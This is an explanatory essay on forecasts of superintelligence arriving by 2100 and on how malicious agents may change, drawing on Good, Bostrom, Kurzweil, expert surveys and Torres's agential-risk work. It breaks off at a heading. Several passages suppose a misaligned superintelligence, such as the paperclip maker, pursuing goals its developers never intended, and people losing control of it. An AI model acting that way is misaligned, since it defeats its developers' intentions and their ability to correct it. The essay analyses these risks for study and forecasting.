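# Superintelligence by 2100 and the Changing Distribution of Malicious Agents

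## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about when such a system might arrive. A much smaller literature covers malicious agents, meaning people, groups, states or machines that intend serious harm, and how many of them could cause a catastrophe as powerful technology spreads. A short exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2016 discussed the two subjects together.

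The philosopher Émile Torres, posting there as philosophytorres, had written about agential risk, Torres's term for the danger that comes from whoever uses a technology rather than the technology itself. A reader asked how the number of potentially dangerous agents would change over time. Torres saw strong reasons to expect more ecoterrorists and more apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres had weaker evidence that environmental instability would worsen conflicts and so produce more malicious agents with idiosyncratic motives. Torres was unsure about the other types, but suspected that at least one superintelligence would exist by the end of the century. Another participant expected the number of dangerous agents to grow because small organisations and even individuals were gaining access to powerful technology. This commenter wrote that humanity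 was certainly doomed if a teenager could make a dangerous biological virus as easily as a computer virus.

Torres expected more people to want a catastrophe, while the other participant expected more people to be able to cause one.

The remark about superintelligence belongs in an answer about dangerous agents because Torres counted a superintelligence as one of them, alongside four human types. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) defined an agent as any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions, and a tool as any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends. By these definitions, a narrow AI system is a tool, and an AI system becomes an agent once it reaches human-level intelligence. This distinction is probably too neat, because an AI system well short of human level in some respects can still carry out a long plan unattended, and the owner of a superintelligence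 might keep it under control and use it as a tool.

A superintelligence might also protect people by watching for dangerous agents. In another comment, philosophytorres wrote that if many individuals could each cause a catastrophe alone, the world would need centralized surveillance, and that this would make it more important to solve the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence to its makers' intentions. A superintelligence strong enough to stop every dangerous agent on Earth would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. If it failed, nobody would be able to correct the failure.

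A superintelligence could be a new dangerous agent, a weapon for existing ones or a guard against them, so a forecast of dangerous agents to 2100 that ignores it leaves out what may be the largest influence on the result. The arrival date also matters for the joint question, because a superintelligence that arrives before individuals can make weapons of mass destruction would face different threats from one that arrives afterwards. Torres called the date immaterial in the 2016 paper because the argument there was only that a superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came.

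### What counts as superintelligence

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every field of interest, but this doesn't specify which humans. An older wording, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) takes from a survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The best humans are the better standard, because a machine could far exceed the average person at chemistry and still know less than a chemist.

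The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "greatly" numerically. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on some scale and the best human scored 80, a superintelligence would need to score 140.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They add that the system should finish perhaps ten times faster. They exclude AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

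Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than superintelligence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether HLMI is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same core definition. But the questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Bostrom gave researchers in 2012 and 2013, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same label for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That standard is far weaker, so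 the dates from the two sets of surveys refer to different events.

Two newer terms mark stages on the way to superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

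Forecasters watch for SAR because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. In 2016 Torres described this as a "seed AI" that modifies its own code. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader loop in which AI speeds up research, and the research lets developers build more capable systems and run more of them, which speeds up research further. This loop could make the yearly percentage growth rate rise, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it stays constant. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would eventually bend the growth curve into an S, at a point nobody yet knows.

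To see how much the definitions differ, suppose an AI system slightly outperforms the best specialist in every kind of desk work, including AI research, but costs more per hour than a junior bookkeeper and cannot wire a house.

- It is a TED-AI, if "tasks" means cognitive tasks, and almost certainly a SAR.
- It is not HLMI, because the bookkeeper is cheaper and the electrician is better.
- It is not a superintelligence, because its margin over the best humans is slight, and it falls further short of the DeepMind standard, since ten thousand specialists working together for a decade would probably beat it.

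A laboratory could announce this system as the end of human expertise while a critic denied that superintelligence had arrived, and neither would have to be wrong about what the system can do.

None of these definitions includes a fixed test, either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, chooses the tasks used to support the claim, and that performance on those tasks is only as general as the tasks themselves. Definitions that use the phrase "virtually all" are open to the same dispute over which tasks to test.

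### Malice, error and indifference

A malicious agent is one that intends serious harm. The term covers agents ranging from a criminal gang that shuts down hospitals for ransom to an omnicidal agent, which wants everyone dead. Much of the danger described in the literature comes from agents that do not intend serious harm.

Torres distinguishes terror, in which an agent causes harm on purpose, from error, such as a hobbyist accidentally releasing a pathogen. Torres thinks far more agents could cause a catastrophe by error than would cause one on purpose. A single event can involve both, when a malicious agent makes a mistake and causes a larger or different disaster than it planned. For example, a doomsday cult preparing an attack might accidentally release its weapon early, and a state that wanted only to win a nuclear war might misjudge how many missiles would cause a nuclear winter.

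Indifference differs from both malice and error. In the standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips takes human bodies apart for their atoms. It bears people no ill will and makes no mistake in pursuing its goal; any mistake was the programmers'. AI researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or acts in ways its developers did not intend. Torres thought this kind of catastrophe more likely than one caused by a machine that hates humanity, but allowed that someone might deliberately build a hostile machine. In that case, both the builder and the machine would be malicious agents.

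A strict count of malicious agents excludes the paperclip maker, the kind of superintelligence that Torres and many others fear most. The 2016 question was about "potentially dangerous agents", a wider class that includes the paperclip maker.

Some risks have no single culprit. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sorts the catastrophic risks from AI into intentional ones such as malicious use, accidental ones, "agentic" ones that come from an AI system's own misaligned goals, and structural ones such as arms races, where each party may act sensibly but their combined actions still lead to disaster. Torres later gave more attention to responsibility without intent. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) argues for combining the older question of who would want a global catastrophe with the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from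 who would be most responsible if one had happened.

### The parts of a distribution

The distribution of malicious agents covers how many there are of each kind, what they want, and how much harm they can do. A technology can change any one of these without changing the others.

Wider access to a technology gives more people the capability to do harm. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023), a series critical of such warnings, quotes at length an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord made this argument about biotechnology. Ord said that as the technology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with omnicidal tendencies grows thousands or millions of times larger. In this argument, the number of omnicidal people stays the same, but more of them have the means to act. How worrying that is depends on how rare the motive is, which we cannot infer from the size of the pool.

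Uplift is the capability that AI adds, measured as how much more harm an agent can do with AI than without it. Forecasters, including Lifland and colleagues, also use the word in a largely unrelated sense, for the extra productivity that AI gives researchers. Surveillance reduces capability by stopping people who still want to do harm.

People's motives for causing harm can change even if the weapons available to them do not. Torres expected climate change and species loss, both by-products of industry, to radicalise some environmentalists and encourage apocalyptic movements, which tend to arise in societies under extreme stress.

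The number of agents alone can also change, and for machines it can change very fast. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system exactly, including its memories, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. They would also call a collective of millions of such copies a single superintelligence. Whether a hostile collective counts as one agent or several million is therefore partly a matter of convention, and its capability is more informative than the count.

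Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, used a calculation to show how much the number of people with access to a weapon matters, even without malice. Suppose 500 people in a world of ten billion have access to a button that destroys everything, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that all 500 avoid the accident is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%, so destruction within the decade is about 99% likely. That probability falls to about 39% if only 50 people have access, or if all 500 do but each is a tenth as likely to press the button. The calculation assumes that the accidents are independent and that one press is enough, and the second assumption rarely holds for real weapons. Still, the same calculation applies to deliberate use, so a very rare motive can matter once enough people have the means.

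### Reading a forecast

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is only one point on a probability distribution, so it can leave out most of the forecaster's opinion. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Eli Lifland put his median for one milestone at mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He has since moved to much earlier dates, but the shape of that distribution is typical, with a cluster of probability in the near future and a long tail after it.

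With a curve like that, the most likely single year comes before the median. Many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took the title as the date by which the writers expected human-level AI. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The probability that something happens by a given year includes the probability that it happens in any earlier year. Since Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, they must give at least that chance by 2030 and by 2100. A median date is therefore a poor guide to the chance by 2100. A median of 2047 implies only that this chance is at least 50%, and the useful number is how much probability the forecaster leaves beyond 2100. Most forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Grace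 and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A likely war or international ban would be a reason to expect later dates than these forecasts give.

A survey's headline year needs even more careful interpretation, because it may not match any respondent's forecast. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. If half the respondents were sure of arrival by 2030 and the other half were sure it would take until 2150, the average would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there until 2150.

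Wording also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years, and others how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. A consistent forecaster would give the same curve either way, but even odds were 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Respondents gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. Because 2100 falls between the two dates, the same survey supports "more likely than not this century" when the question is about tasks and "less likely than not" when it is about occupations.

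## 1965 to 2023: predictions and surveys of when superintelligence would arrive

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument on which most later forecasts of superintelligence rest. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument remained in use after this prediction failed because none of its steps depends on a date.

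### Good's argument

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

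Step 3 needs more support than Good gave it, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap by starting from the fact that people designed the first machine. Since that machine is a better designer than people are, it can design a new machine more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so the new machine must be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to its successors. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement is, and later critics have mostly focused on this omission.

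The argument also begins with a machine already far above human level, which people would have to build without such a machine's help. Good addressed this in a single sentence, replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no calculation to support that figure.

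Chalmers splits the path into three stages: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he defines as being as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He argues that the first stage will come "before long", by which he means within centuries, and that each later stage will follow within decades. These predictions assume that nothing stops capable designers from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. His argument for the first stage relies on the brain being a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

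Chalmers separates Good's argument from another one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. An intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa. The speed argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that AI systems take over the designing once they reach human level. The first doubling then takes two years. After it the designers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, within which speed would pass every finite level. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for a very large increase before the process stalls.

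Good's technical guesses have proved more accurate than his predicted date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many units working in parallel, to learn by reinforcement much as a child does, and to handle ordinary language with ease. He also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though a few pages later he says it is uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative.

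### Dates from computer hardware

The forecasters who came after Good could extrapolate from the price of computation, which had been falling steadily for decades. They estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and then counted how many doublings would bring computers to that number.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote, based largely on this trend, that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Besides AI, Vinge thought that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

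Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than scientists generally believed, in which case the hardware of the time might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Vinge thought that if this minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. Progress did not level off then, and the period he predicted runs until the end of 2030.

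In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) calculated when supercomputers would match the processing power of the human brain. For an upper estimate of that power, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. His lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the human retina with edge-detection programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024.

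The two estimates of the brain differ by a factor of a thousand, but because growth is exponential, the dates for a given doubling time differ by only eleven to sixteen years. This makes this kind of forecast look more reliable than the numbers it is based on.

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but human-level AI did not arrive with either machine. For the software, he had made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough by about 2012. He also thought that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing its errors backwards through the layers, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest AI models. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had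 only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance.

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and a "Singularity" in 2045. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. Even in the mid-2020s, a consumer graphics card that cost about $2,000 performed only about 10¹⁴. That was enough to fulfil the prediction in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which put the brain at about 10¹⁴ operations per second and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. Researchers still haven't settled which estimate of the brain is closer.

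AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the book the further calculation behind the year 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the world spent $10¹² a year on computing, it would buy a billion times as much, or 10²⁶ operations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ operations per second, and a year's production would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains. Kurzweil calls this point the Singularity.

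AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, could not see why the disruption should wait until machines had a billion times humanity's total computing power, when they would match that total in the early 2030s. It also noted that Kurzweil's argument includes no comparison between the pace of software and the pace of hardware. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and the scenario allows about fifteen years for them. Kurzweil reported that computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year, so his date works only if the doubling speeds up a great deal.

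Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scanning, with effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. The AI systems that have come closest to human level grew out of neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and owe little to brain scans. His date for human-level AI has not yet passed, and forecasts published in 2026 fall close to it. If it turns out right, that will be partly luck. Chalmers had warned that hardware trends were a poor guide because the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. One forecast he listed, a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also relied on hardware trends and wrongly predicted a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

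### The Müller–Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

Surveys average out the eccentricities of individual forecasters, but their results depend heavily on who answers. Vincent Müller and Bostrom collected earlier polls in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds that machines would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

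For their own survey, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups. They asked which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in their weaker sense of the term, and by what years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The table gives each group's median answers.

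| Group | Replies | Even odds of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Participants at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
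| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The survey had no question about superintelligence by 2100, but its answers imply a rough minimum probability. If HLMI arrived by 2070, the thirty years allowed for superintelligence to follow would end by 2100. The most cited authors gave median estimates of a 90% chance of HLMI by 2070 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, which imply at least a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of superintelligence by 2100. The same calculation for the enthusiasts for general intelligence gives 81% (0.9 × 0.9) by 2095. For all respondents together, a straight line between the 2040 and 2075 figures gives about an 84% chance of HLMI by 2070, and multiplying that by their 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years gives about 63% by 2100.

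These figures are minimums because superintelligence could also follow a late HLMI quickly or an early one slowly. They are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of separate questions, which may come from different people, and assuming that the second step takes equally long whenever the first one happens. Respondents were also forecasting superiority in "most professions", which falls a little short of superintelligence. Still, the typical expert in this survey in effect gave superintelligence about even odds or better by the end of the century.

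The reliability of that result depends on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The pooled median of 2040 matches that of the general-intelligence group, the largest of the four, while the other groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. Some sceptics refused to take part on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told the organisers that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

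To check whether people like Dreyfus had skewed the result by not replying, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, too few to settle the question. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did, and the third gave an answer between the median and the mean of their own group.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* leaves "never" answers out of its averages, which makes its dates earlier. Respondents could tick a box to say that HLMI would never reach a given probability. Only 4% ticked it for the 50% mark, but 16.5% did for the 90% mark. Counting those answers as infinitely late would push the 90% date past 2075.

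The experts' answers about research approaches are a useful check on what they knew. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%) ranked lower, but together they produced most of the progress of the following decade.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed a much broader sample and used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey went to authors at the same two conferences. The 2023 survey added four publication venues and had 2,778 respondents, which made it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

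Each survey also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labour", meaning the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even odds of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
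| Chance of machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The expected date of HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, about fourteen months later. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. The larger sample in 2023 does not explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the others. Researchers had changed their minds. The 2022 survey gave readers no reason to expect this, and a mid-century forecast that could move so far in little over a year was not firmly held.

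In all three surveys, respondents gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys also included a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Yet the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly right. The median chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI was 20%. The different time limits explain some of the difference between these answers, and imprecise replies probably explain some of it too.

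The 2023 figures imply a lower chance of superintelligence by 2100 than the earlier survey did. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of HLMI, give at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The minimum for 2100 is higher because HLMI could also arrive between 2047 and 2070. If the chance of HLMI by 2070 were 70%, for example, the minimum for 2100 would be 42%. Replacing HLMI with full automation of labour, which has a less than 50% chance of arriving by 2070, lowers that minimum to less than 30%.

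### Wording, respondents and milestones

The gap between HLMI and full automation was more than sixty years in every one of these surveys, so a single unusual sample doesn't explain it. Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might contribute to the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also answered the full automation question after estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thinking of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

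The fixed-year wording also produced later dates than the fixed-probability wording in all three surveys. Psychologists had seen this effect in other forecasts, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, found no guidance on which wording gives more accurate answers, so it averaged the two. The effect cannot account for the shift in 2023, because even the fixed-year answers put HLMI 34 years away that year, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

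Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level in a single area, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation when researchers were asked about those directly.

In 2016, forecasts varied with where respondents had studied. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field did not predict their forecasts. If the forecasts came mainly from technical knowledge, one would expect citations and experience to predict them better than place of study.

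Selection bias seems a smaller problem in the 2016 survey than in the Müller–Bostrom survey. The 2016 invitation did not mention superintelligence, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to reply, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between respondents and a sample of non-respondents. A separate 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh put a nearly identical question to a wider range of specialists and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The different groups agreed quite well, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they were experts in building AI who had not been chosen for skill at forecasting.

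The forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check, and some were too late while others were too early. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for 32 tasks became earlier by an average of one year. For all but six of 39 tasks, respondents in 2023 gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do the task within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a house and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

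The most important forecast for an intelligence explosion is when machines could do AI research. In the 2016 survey, the median time until machines could replace AI researchers was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. All three groups expected machines to replace surgeons within 31 to 46 years. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, including AI research, within 45 years. That is inconsistent with the later dates for replacing AI researchers, though different subsets of respondents answered these questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. Of the four occupations named, AI researcher was the only one for which later surveys gave an earlier date than in 2016.

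### Cotra's model and the 2022 tournament

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that improved on Bostrom's and Kurzweil's hardware-based forecasts. She estimated when someone could afford to train a system as powerful as a brain, which takes far more computation than running one, as they had considered. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which might arrive before superintelligence.

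The model starts with several guesses, or "biological anchors", for how much computation training transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. The lowest, 10²⁴ operations, treats training like a human childhood, with a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or some thirty years. The highest, about 10⁴¹, covers all the computation done in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors in between assume neural networks of roughly brain-like size and vary with how much data each learning step needs. Cotra weighted the anchors, then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would raise their spending. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the largest affordable training run meets the requirement.

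Grace and colleagues give the median date from Cotra's model as 2052. By 2022 Cotra's own median had moved to 2040. The model's main strength is that critics can change one assumption and see how the date changes. But its anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the date depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

Other models that forecasters had built by 2023 disagreed even more. One that assumed researchers would copy a human brain in software had a median of 2064. Two more gave dates after 2100, and one based on an estimate of how many scientific insights were still missing gave a date after the year 3000. Forecasts based directly on people's judgement were closer together. In 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043, and the forecasting website Metaculus had a median of 2039. The Metaculus median had fallen to 2031 by 2025.

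The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts, argued over them in teams and had the chance to revise. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report these medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

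- superforecasters (88 people): 0.38% (0.10–0.75%)
- AI experts: 3% (0.49–10%)
- experts on nuclear and biological risks: 2% (1.00–4.03%)
- experts on existential risk in general (15 people): 4.75% (1.9–14%)

The AI experts thus saw about eight times as much danger as the superforecasters. Neither group is obviously more credible. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on questions that resolve in 2100. People who choose to study a danger probably thought it serious beforehand. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts predate the shift in opinion in the 2023 survey.

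That survey also asked about AI's long-run effects, with no deadline, and the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Answers about extinction also varied with the wording of the question. When asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, 47% of respondents gave more than 10%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, 51% did, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

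Researchers worried about human misuse at least as widely. In 2023, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The survey results don't show whether they thought this especially likely or especially disastrous. The tournament's extinction figures are similarly ambiguous. A superforecaster could arrive at 0.38% by doubting that superintelligence will exist by 2100, or by expecting it well before then and thinking that people will almost certainly survive it.

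## 2016: which agents would destroy the world if they could

Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey worried about AI helping dangerous groups, but nobody asked them which groups they had in mind. Torres had complained of a similar gap in 2016, writing that scholars of human extinction described weapons in detail but mentioned "psychopaths", "terrorists" or "malevolent governments" only in passing, without explaining how these differ.

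Torres published three versions of a better list in 2016. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016), published in February, named four types of agent. The long paper in August added rogue states as a fifth, and a shorter article in December added a small school of philosophers.

### An agent and a tool

Destroying the world takes both a weapon and someone to use it. Torres calls this combination an agent–tool coupling and illustrates it with two imaginary worlds. World X, whose inhabitants almost never resort to violence, has many technologies that could each wipe them out. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Torres thinks that having fewer of these technologies does not make World Y safer than World X.

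If the danger is roughly the number of people who could destroy the world multiplied by the chance that each of them does, even a very large number of people can pose little danger when that chance is tiny. The comparison works because it sets the chance close to zero. Real populations are mixed, though, and a world with a billion armed pacifists would not be safe if it also had a hundred armed people who weren't pacifists. People in X might also destroy it by accident.

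In the December article, Torres conceded that people have hardly changed in 30,000 years, while their technology has changed enormously. If that continues, the danger will change between now and 2100 mostly because the tools change, even though agents matter just as much at any given moment.

### The doomsday button

To find the agents who matter most, Torres imagines that everyone has access to a doomsday button and asks who would press it on purpose. The answer depends on whether the button would cause extinction or a permanent and severe decline, which Torres calls stagnation. Humanity would stagnate, for example, if everyone permanently lived as North Koreans do now, or as our ancestors did in the Stone Age.

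Someone who knowingly presses an extinction button must be both willing to die and omnicidal, because the button kills them along with everyone else. Very few agents are both. A suicide bomber accepts death for the sake of a group that will outlive him, while a conqueror may be willing to kill millions but wants to rule the survivors. Human extinction would also have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aim of reclaiming Northern Ireland.

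Collapse asks less of an agent. Someone could try to cripple civilisation permanently while hoping to survive, and without wanting anybody dead.

The button test suits people better than machines, since a machine could outlive humanity and would not need to accept its own destruction. The test also assumes that agents know what their weapons will do. Members of a cult who expected the faithful to survive would fail the test by refusing to press an extinction button, but they might still release something that killed everyone, including the faithful. Torres counts such a release as error.

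### The four human types

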